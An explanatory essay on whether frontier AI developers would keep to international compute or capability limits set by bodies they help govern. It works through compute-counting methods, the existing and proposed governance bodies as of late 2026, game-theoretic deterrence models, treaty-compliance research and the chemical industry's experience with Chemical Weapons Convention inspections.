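# Would AI Companies Accept Limits on Compute or Capabilities from International Bodies They Help Govern?

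## What would it mean to accept a limit from a body one helps govern?

A handful of companies known as frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. As these models have grown stronger, some politicians, researchers and company heads have argued that governments should agree internationally on how far and how fast development may go. An international body set up to do this might cap the computing power a company may use on one model, or forbid the release of models above a certain level of ability. It would probably have to give the companies some part in its work, because they have most of the technical knowledge it would need. It is unclear whether they would then keep to its limits, including limits that made them lose money or a lead over a rival. As of December 2026 no such body exists for AI, so nobody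 has seen how the companies would respond to one.

### Compute, limits and thresholds

"Compute" is the field's word for the computing power that goes into training or running an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common estimate of the compute that a training run needs is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words it learns from). The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model so that the next prediction is better. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion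 training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is just under 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". A company may cross this threshold, but it must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act sets no ceiling on training compute. A compute limit would set one, such as a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP or a yearly cap on the compute used for all research into stronger models. A capability limit would apply to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. For example, a body might prohibit the release of any model able to break into a power grid unaided until its developer has shown that certain safeguards work.

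Companies may accept thresholds far more readily than ceilings. *Measuring Training Compute*, a paper from the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, treats total compute as a temporary stand-in for capability, and passing a compute threshold as one of several possible triggers for a closer look at the model.

The same brief shows how much a compute figure can depend on the counting method. A developer can put the details of the model into a formula, or it can multiply the number of days its chips ran by the chips' peak speed. The Forum regards the formula as more precise but accepts both. If the developer of the model above used chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and ran them at 40 per cent of that speed, the run would need about 260,000 chip-days. Multiplying those by the peak speed gives 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than double the formula's result and above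 the European threshold, while the formula's result is below it.

Deciding what to leave out of the count is harder. The Frontier Model Forum recommends ignoring compute spent on versions of a model that the developer later discards, since nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model. That is sensible for estimating how capable the finished model will be. But if the aim were to cap all the compute a company uses to make future models stronger, discarded experiments would be among the main things to count. Counting only training compute also misses the compute a model uses while it works on an answer. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, credit growth in that kind of compute with solving problems that people had thought required human-level intelligence. Whoever writes the counting rules therefore decides much of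 what a limit means, which is one reason a company's place in the body matters.

### What counts as helping to govern

In the weakest form of helping to govern, a body or government only consults the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he set out plans for an international agreement on AI. They could give him their views, but he didn't have to follow them.

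Consultation gives a company too little influence to qualify as helping to govern. It has more if its engineers sit on a technical committee that writes definitions and tests, and this can be enough, because a committee that decides what counts toward a limit can loosen that limit without voting on it. A company has still more influence if it helps draft the rules, as AI developers did with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A vote gives it a share in the final decision, and a veto lets it block one.

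Companies can have influence without a seat on the governing body. Politico's reporters, whose analysis appears in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, think Burnham's plan would need the approval of the United States, China and a technology industry with the power of a nation state. If they are right, the companies hold something close to an informal veto over an agreement in which nobody has yet offered them a formal role.

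The danger is regulatory capture, in which a rule-making body comes to favor the interests of those it regulates. A company may be more willing to keep to a limit it helped write, but it may also have made sure that the limit required little of it.

### Five steps of acceptance

Accepting a limit can commit a company to very little or a great deal. The easiest step is to say publicly that the limit would be a good thing. Amodei came close to this in a November 2026 essay on AI legislation, whose principles included measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The second step is to sign a commitment, as leading developers did with the frontier safety commitments agreed in Seoul in 2024, which Shamir and Khullar note were voluntary.

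The third and fourth steps are both obeying a limit, but they differ in how much the company gives up. Suppose that a body capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP. A company planning the 9 × 10^24 run described earlier would comply without changing anything, which is the third step. Another company might have planned a run of 5 × 10^25, already rented the chips, and known that a rival was close behind. If it trained a smaller model to stay under the cap, it would reach the fourth step, obeying when that means giving up a lot. A limit's depth is how far it makes a company depart from what it would otherwise have done, so the same cap is shallow for the first company and deep for the second.

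The fifth step is to submit to inspection and penalties, so that compliance no longer depends on the company's word. Britain's current arrangement falls well short of this. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and has offered them help with independent evaluation from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but companies can decline. Anthropic recently withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the report is accurate, a company whose chief executive argues for independent evaluators could still turn one away. Under the fifth step, it could not refuse, or would face a penalty if it did.

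A company does not have to go through these steps in order. The law can subject a company to inspection and fines even if it never endorsed a limit, and some companies may warmly endorse limits but go no further.

### The bodies that exist in December 2026

| Body | What it is | Can it set a limit? | Do companies have a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Association of frontier developers, founded in 2023 | No. It recommends practices | Yes. Companies are the members |
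| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with oversight of general-purpose models under the AI Act | In part. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a particular model in the EU | No. Companies can advise and comment |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Link between government testing bodies, launched in 2024 | No. It works on research and testing methods | No |
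| US–China AI dialogue | Talks between two governments, begun in September 2026 | No. Its announced business is incident alerts and testing practices | None announced |
| "Manchester Compact" | British proposal for a G20 agreement in November 2027 | Not as proposed | None proposed |

None of the five combines the power to set a limit with a seat for the companies. The EU AI Office comes closest to having that power, but it covers only the European market and acts on individual models for stated reasons. The Forum comes closest to giving companies control, but it includes no governments and can't compel anyone. The network of institutes depends on what its members contribute, and the US institute brings little money. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping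 point* (2026).

The US–China dialogue involves the right governments, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but its agenda is narrow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of major AI incidents. The two sides later set the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, ten days before the planned round, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

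President Trump's position shifted from one day to the next. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 20 November, he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

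Specialists do not expect the dialogue to become a regulator soon. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship can support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in the same article that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The companies would then supply information to the dialogue but would have no role in running it.

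The British proposal has a wider membership and is vaguer. Burnham presented it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, after the AI Security Institute had warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. He wants the G20 group of major economies to agree on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office mentioned no ceiling on compute or capability, although the first guardrail could become a capability limit if governments decided that nobody should build a system beyond human control.

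The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham hopes for a signed agreement in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. According to the Politico analysis relayed by enikos.gr, few people know what form the compact will take, and Britain will probably begin private talks in Miami but make no substantial move there. The group's past work on AI suggests the compact will be non-binding, as the G20's AI Principles of 2019 were (Turobov, 2025, *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*).

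### Why the evidence is indirect

There is no such body to observe, so predictions about how the companies would behave have to rest on other cases. Older industries offer the longest record. Chemical manufacturers have been subject to arms-control inspections, chip makers to export rules and oil producers to quotas. AI is harder to inspect than chemicals, because an inspector can sample the contents of a tank, while a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. But AI may be easier to monitor in another respect, since a few companies do most of the frontier work and inspectors would have fewer of them to visit. Governments also tend to sign limits that their industries can accept, so a high compliance rate may show only that the limit demanded little.

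AI developers' own record is more relevant, but it is only a few years old. The rules they helped write or agreed to, from the EU's Code of Practice to the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, mostly call for plans, tests, audits and reports. Publishing a safety plan on time requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that a company would abandon a training run it had already paid for. Outsiders also tend to learn of a breach only when the company discloses it or an employee leaks it, so a clean record may mean that nobody checked.

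The remaining evidence is what the companies say they would accept, including calls by several of their leaders in 2026 for slower development. These statements address the question directly, but they are easy to make. An executive may call for a limit believing that no government will impose it, or because it would restrict a rival more. Companies also often offer restraint only if their competitors do the same, and nobody can test those offers until an institution can hold all the companies to a limit. Conversely, a company that lobbies hard against a proposed limit might still obey it once it bound everyone, if it had feared stopping alone.

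## When does a company gain from keeping to a shared limit?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company earns more by breaking a shared limit whatever its rivals do. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, it prefers to keep to the limit if its rivals do, and breaks it only if it expects them to break it. Both games can end in a race, but an international body would have to act differently in each to stop it.

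### Two games

The table shows what one company earns, in billions of dollars, depending on what it and a single rival do. The figures are invented.

| Game | Company's choice | Rival keeps to the limit | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Break | 5 | 1 |
| Assurance game | Keep | 5 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Break | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that breaks the limit earns 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival breaks it too. The rival faces the same choice, so both break the limit and earn 1 each instead of 3. In the assurance game, the 5 and the 3 are swapped, so each company earns 5 if both hold back and only 3 if it alone breaks the limit. This may be because the added risk of an accident that would shut the whole market outweighs the lead over its rival. A company then does best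 to keep to the limit if it trusts its rival to do the same, and to break it otherwise.

Suppose the company thinks its rival will keep to the limit with probability p. The company then earns 5p on average by keeping to the limit and 3p + (1 − p) by breaking it, so it gains from restraint if p is above one third, which takes little trust in a single rival. With five rivals, any one of which could spoil the arrangement, the chance that all five keep to the limit must be above one third. If they decide independently, each must be about 80 per cent likely to do so.

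In an assurance game, a body may only need to show each company that the others are keeping to the limit. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has to change what the companies stand to gain or lose. Repeated dealings can partly do this, since a company that cheats may face retaliation later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, which is another name for an assurance game, and that any change that solves the dilemma would also solve the stag hunt. A body that isn't sure which game its members are in can therefore plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

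### Which game are AI developers in?

Whether a company gains from keeping to a shared limit may depend on what the limit covers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses game theory to test AI models on safety risks, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that the argument for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) rests on a prisoner's dilemma. It disputes that argument because racing may not be in the racer's own interest if it makes catastrophe more likely and pushes opponents to race as well.

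The risk of disaster can make companies better off if they all develop safely, even when each would earn more in the short run by cutting corners. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe developer earns 2.4 in a round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Two unsafe developers therefore earn more in any single round than two safe ones, but they also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe developers can expect 59 each and two unsafe ones 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the chance that a developer who never chooses safety loses everything. Once p passes about 13 per cent, both would do better if both were safe, but each would still earn more in any given round by being unsafe.

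Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when danger alone would make two profit-seeking firms slow down. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

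In the simplest version of the model, the risk has a constant value λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If λ is smaller than the cost of slowing together, the firms race, and no promise to hold back will last. If λ is larger than the cost of slowing alone, a leader gains by slowing even against a rival that never does, so a race at full speed can't last. Between these values, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and both outcomes are stable.

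In an example with risk in this middle range, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both keep pace with safety research, and about 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead would earn 0.340 if it slowed for a while as its rival raced, so it keeps racing. A body could help these firms just by getting them to slow down together. But the model assumes that the firms agree about the danger. If one thought disaster much less likely than the other did, it might think racing worthwhile even though its rival saw the situation as an assurance game.

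### What it takes to deter a breach

Where fear of disaster isn't enough, a company's choice depends on what else it could lose. Call the gain from a breach G and the chance of detection q. A company caught breaking the limit pays a penalty S and also loses V, the value of the cooperation that its breach brings to an end. It does better to keep to the limit when

G < q(S + V)

Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion would earn an extra $2 billion from a forbidden training run, and the chance of detection is one half. The fine, S, is 3 per cent of turnover, the highest rate the EU's AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. That is $1.5 billion, with an expected cost of $750 million. For the company to hold back, S and V together must exceed $4 billion, so V must exceed $2.5 billion. If V were zero, the fine would have to exceed 8 per cent of turnover. With the 3 per cent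 fine and a one-in-five chance of detection, V would have to exceed $8.5 billion.

V is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and it depends on what rivals do. If they are already breaking the limit, there is little cooperation left to lose, and the fine has to provide nearly all the deterrence. V also depends on how much the company cares about the future. *Cooperation Deterrence and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, a study of how regulators and firms come to cooperate, says cooperation requires firms to value later encounters enough to forgo a quick gain from evasion. An AI developer that believed one decisive lead would settle the competition might put V close to zero.

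The penalty can be lost sales instead of a fine. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models an AI race in which outsiders may discover that a developer skipped its safety precautions, and customers then refuse its products. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that the penalty has to be at least as large as the violator's possible gain, but doesn't have to match the harm done to others.

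Slow detection also weakens deterrence. Fudenberg and Koh extended their model to firms that develop AI in secret and reveal their progress only when they deploy it. The longer a rival takes to find out, the bigger the lead a firm can build before the rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, restraint may hold only if this delay is short.

So far the condition assumes that the body never punishes a company by mistake. Mistakes are quite possible, because different counting methods can put the same training run on either side of a compute threshold. If a company that kept to the limit still had a one-in-ten chance of punishment, complying would protect it less, and the V needed in the example would rise from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

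### Depth and the trouble with compliance rates

A company gains nothing by breaching a cap set above anything it planned to do. As the limit gets stricter, the gain from a breach, G, rises. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cut tariffs by 5 per cent would hold if each country answered a breach by withdrawing its own cuts for two periods. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if a single breach ended cooperation forever, the deepest cut the countries could sustain was 37.19 per cent. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but a body that can impose only mild penalties faces the same kind of ceiling on how strict its limits can be.

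Compliance rates can therefore be a poor way to compare two limits. Suppose every firm in an industry plans to use the same amount of compute. One rule requires each firm to cut that amount by 5 per cent, and all of them obey. Another requires a 30 per cent cut, and only 60 per cent of firms obey, while the rest carry on as planned. The second rule reduces total compute by 18 per cent, against 5 per cent for the first. The firms that break it might also expand to take business from those that obey, but they would have to use over 32.5 per cent more compute than planned before the second rule reduced the total by less than the first.

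This arithmetic applies to harms that depend on the industry's total, such as pollution. Some dangers from AI may depend mainly on the most capable model anyone has built, so which companies comply can matter more than how many do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm alone determines the level of risk. If the leader is among the 40 per cent that break the stricter rule, the most dangerous model may arrive as early as it would have without a rule, and the mild cut that everybody obeyed would have done more good.

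### Are breaches accidents or choices?

How strong the penalties must be depends partly on why members break rules. Two papers from the 1990s set out the main opposing views. Both are about governments that sign treaties, but an international limit on AI would probably reach companies through governments.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. Governments don't have to sign agreements that go against their interests, their officials tend to follow established rules because rethinking each decision takes time, and most governments feel bound by what they have signed. Chayes and Chayes often blamed noncompliance on unclear treaties, governments' lack of means to carry them out, or changes that took longer than expected. For example, four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals,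 only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption as required. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help, which fines would not have provided.

A frontier developer accused of breaking a limit could hardly blame a lack of technical skill, but it might well argue that the limit was ambiguous. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence while a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such tests. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against its own rules and concluded that it complied, usually because of design limits that outsiders couldn't necessarily see. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. An AI company could similarly use its own way of counting and decide in good faith that a training run fell below a cap.

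Chayes and Chayes took it as a working assumption that governments tend to comply with treaties, since they thought nobody could measure compliance in general. Downs and colleagues agreed that governments usually comply, but disagreed about why. They argued that a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. Governments may likewise obey most treaties because they avoid signing the ones they would be tempted to break. On this view, the Montreal Protocol's success looks less impressive, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. So does compliance with SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

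More demanding rules gave governments more reason to cheat. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped warship sizes, but Downs and colleagues point out that Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. Poor drafting or a lack of means to comply is unlikely to explain such breaches.

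Stronger enforcement can make a costly rule work, as it did with oil tankers. For more than two decades, limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success. In 1978 governments required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks cost money and took up cargo space, but compliance became almost perfect. Part of the reason was that a port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. In the compliance condition, S went up, and q probably did too, because an inspector can check a tank in port more easily than a discharge at sea.

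The argument for enforcement also has weak points. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that governments had agreed to some deep arms cuts without strong enforcement provisions, although they attributed much of this to the collapse of the Soviet system. They also thought that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. For AI, cheaper ways to make models safe might therefore improve compliance more than a larger fine would, by reducing what a company gains from a breach.

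Chayes and Chayes's account probably fits duties such as reporting and testing better, since a company loses little by complying and may be unsure what the rule requires. A ceiling that forces a company to abandon a profitable training run is closer to the cases that worried Downs and colleagues.

### What a company's role changes

*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, by Malesky and Taussig, reports an experiment in Vietnam that avoided the problem of easy pieces because every firm faced the same rule. The researchers worked with a business chamber tied to the government on a draft regulation to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. The study covered 1,200 firms, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. The researchers randomly assigned the firms to three groups. They told the first group what the draft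 required and invited it to comment, told the second what the draft required without inviting comment, and told the third only about the chamber's general work. About a year later, safety experts came to audit the factories.

Invited firms were 8 to 10 per cent more likely to let the auditors in. If every firm that refused counts as breaking the rule, the invited firms complied with 42 per cent of the relevant requirements on average, compared with 36 per cent for the control group. Advance information didn't explain the difference, which suggests that ignorance of the rule was not the main obstacle. Winning favourable changes to the rule doesn't seem to explain it either, since about 72 per cent of the invited firms made no comment clear enough to alter the rule, and the effect was larger when Malesky and Taussig left out the firms that did.

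They attribute the result to legitimacy, meaning acceptance that an authority has the right to make rules and uses that right competently and fairly. The share of firms that thought regulators knew enough about their industry rose by 24 percentage points among those invited to comment and by 17 points among the rest. Managers who see a limit as legitimate may feel they ought to obey it even when they expect to get away with breaking it. But the effect was modest, with compliance still below half, and is unlikely to outweigh a gain of $2 billion.

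Companies left outside the body may not share this benefit. Malesky and Taussig (2019) surveyed 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City and found that those who learned other firms had participated thought better of the state's authority to regulate, but not of the rule itself. Similarly, a developer without a seat might respect the body more because its rivals had seats, but still dislike the limit.

Helping to govern a body could encourage compliance in other ways. Engineers who run large training jobs can spot a definition that would be impossible to apply. Companies can also learn whether their rivals are complying, which could be enough to sustain restraint in an assurance game. Xinyuan Dai notes that scholars have long considered providing this kind of information a main function of international institutions, but have made little effort to specify how institutions do it. People may also be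 reluctant to break rules they wrote. Chayes and Chayes cite an account of the early years of GATT, the post-war trade agreement, when many of the officials at its meetings had drafted the rules and would have found a violation personally embarrassing.

Regulatory capture could leave the international body with a weak limit even if nobody acted corruptly. A ceiling on compute could cost each frontier developer billions of dollars, while everyone would share the benefit of a slightly safer world. The developers therefore have far more reason than any ordinary citizen to attend every meeting, hire experts and argue over definitions. The body would also depend on them for the facts it needed to judge their arguments.

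Malesky and Taussig's experiment is a poor guide to this danger. It opened consultation to a broad range of firms in a country where large, well-connected companies had often shaped policy through informal contacts. A body for AI would have only a few powerful companies to consult, which is closer to what the experiment was meant to improve on.

Capture can produce a strict rule as well as a lenient one. Established companies may support a strict rule if it mainly restricts newcomers, and they could then gain from it while obeying it in full. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warned in 2026 that government intervention in AI could mostly protect incumbents and their profits.

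A limit can also fail even when everyone keeps to it. Chayes and Chayes report that members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

The gain from participation could disappear if companies used their role to soften the limit even slightly. Suppose a rule required equally large firms to cut compute by 30 per cent, and a role for companies raised compliance from 36 to 42 per cent, as the invitation to comment did in Vietnam. Without the companies' involvement, the rule would reduce total compute by 10.8 per cent. If they got the cut reduced to 25 per cent, more of them would comply, but total compute would fall by only 10.5 per cent.

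## How did the chemical, biotechnology and nuclear industries respond to arms-control inspection?

The American chemical industry supported international inspections of its plants under a ban on chemical weapons and helped write the rules for them. The American drug industry opposed routine visits under a proposed biological weapons agreement, which the United States then rejected. Nuclear companies in West Germany and Japan accepted inspectors, but only after their governments had negotiated tight limits on where the inspectors could go and how long they could stay.

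### Why chemical makers backed a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, checks that member countries comply. Its inspectors have to visit ordinary factories because nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard agent in a single step, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress.

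During the First World War, some American chemical manufacturers were heavily involved in making chemical weapons, and they later lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of these weapons in war. The Office of Technology Assessment traces the industry's change of position to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could ruin their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade body, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to protect. The CMA also thought it would do better to help shape a treaty than to wait for one it disliked, and that opposing a ban would look very bad.

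The chemical industry described the ban as requiring little of American companies. Congress had voted in 1985 to end military production of chemical weapons and begin destroying the stockpile. In a letter urging ratification, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the CMA's board said that the treaty required other nations to do what the United States was already doing. The treaty therefore added little to the limits on what American companies could make, and the main burden on them was paperwork and inspections.

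Companies had several ways to influence the inspection rules. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) reports that in the late 1970s Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, held disarmament workshops that included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States. The CMA later set up a group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met US officials regularly. In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, among them representatives of companies with about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Afterwards an industry forum met regularly in Geneva, where governments were negotiating the treaty. Only governments could agree to the text, but chemical companies helped draft the inspection procedures, the reporting forms and the protections for business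 secrets.

In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts also urged negotiators to open more plants to inspectors. The draft then focused on plants that produced chemicals with known weapons uses, most of which were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections at any plant in the world that could make weapons agents or their ingredients. Foreign competitors would then share the burden, and any one plant would still be unlikely to be inspected. In exchange, the associations wanted procedures to let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

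Negotiators widened the system, though by less than the industry had suggested. The US government liked the industry's proposal at first but backed away when it realised inspectors might enter sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower system, to protect their young chemical industries. On this point the companies were willing to accept more inspection than their governments were.

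### What the treaty asks of a company

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous and commercially useful they are. A fourth group covers most other organic chemicals. The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's summary of the main duties.

| Group | What it covers | Company reports output above | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
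| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and their final-stage ingredients, with little or no commercial use | 100 grams | 24 hours | Depends on the agreement for each site |
| Schedule 2 | Possible agents and other key ingredients, with low to moderate commercial use | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Old weapons agents and other ingredients, with high commercial use | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
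| Other organic chemicals | Chemicals on none of the schedules | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The quantities in the table are only reporting thresholds. Routine inspections of Schedule 3 plants start at 200 tonnes a year, and a plant can make thousands of tonnes if it declares them and admits inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention caps quantities only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold at most one tonne of them at any time, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. One small approved facility may make them in reaction vessels of up to 100 litres, and other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. These rules are the treaty's closest equivalent to a compute limit, but almost nobody sells Schedule 1 chemicals, so a company could obey them without losing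 customers.

The secrecy rules mattered more to companies. The treaty lets them cover sensitive equipment, and governments can negotiate agreements on which parts of a plant inspectors will see. The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one member country asks the OPCW to look for a violation at any site in another. The inspected country can't refuse, but it can negotiate over which rooms, records and samples the inspectors need, which is called managed access. The OPCW's governing council can stop a challenge inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

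The CMA tested these procedures in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants before the United States ratified the treaty, according to a White House fact sheet in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. The association and the White House both concluded that the protections worked, but both were campaigning for ratification. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had less at stake, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. It thought companies could manage the risk of industrial espionage if they prepared carefully, and that inspections might add only slightly to that risk because spies already had many other ways to steal secrets.

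### The ratification fight of 1997

Opponents of the treaty argued that the CMA didn't speak for the whole industry. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out at a hearing in April 1997 that the CMA had 191 member companies, and estimated that the treaty would affect between 3,000 and 8,000 businesses. The White House put the number at about 2,000. According to another fact sheet, the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, about 1,800 of these would only have to tick a box showing the range of their output. Around 140 were likely to face routine inspections and more detailed reporting.

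Small companies could still have more to lose from a visit. Ralph Johnson, a vice president of Dixie Chemical in Texas, told the senators that his company of about 200 people made no scheduled chemicals. It would have to declare its other organic chemicals, which he didn't consider unduly burdensome, but it could then receive an inspection, which he guessed might cost up to $50,000. He worried more that an inspector watching a reactor would learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. A large company that makes a common plastic can often buy such knowledge under licence, so it has few secrets to protect, but a speciality manufacturer may have developed its process itself and have no other advantage over its rivals.

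Johnson's argument helps explain why an association with many large members was so relaxed about inspectors. It also raises the possibility of regulatory capture in favour of established companies. Helms quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee that large companies' ability to deal with bureaucracies kept smaller companies out of their markets. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, answered that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million.

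Even a single company could be on both sides. A Sterling Chemicals executive on the CMA's board signed the association's letter supporting the treaty. The next day, Sterling sent the committee a letter objecting to it, estimating that preparing for and completing one inspection would cost at least $200,000 to $300,000. The people who would have to receive inspectors may therefore have considerable doubts about a treaty even when their trade association endorses it.

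Some fears came from misunderstanding. Wayne Spears, who owned a company that made plastic pipe fittings, had sent more than 10,000 letters against the treaty, but Senator Joe Biden said Spears's company would not be subject to inspection. An oil refiner expected to spend as much as $500,000 a year on compliance, though Biden's statement listed oil refineries among the exempt industries. Evidence supported other fears. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection at a rocket propellant factory, where samples taken outside the building revealed classified details of what the propellant contained and how the factory made it. At two chemical plants, inspectors could still detect a batch at least three weeks after production ended.

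Staying out of the treaty would also have cost the industry money. From the start, members could sell Schedule 1 chemicals only to one another. After three years they would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they could sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with assurances about how the chemicals would be used. Biden reminded the committee that the United States had insisted on these restrictions to press other countries to join. The CMA's president said that as much as $600 million a year in exports was at risk (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). That was about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports.

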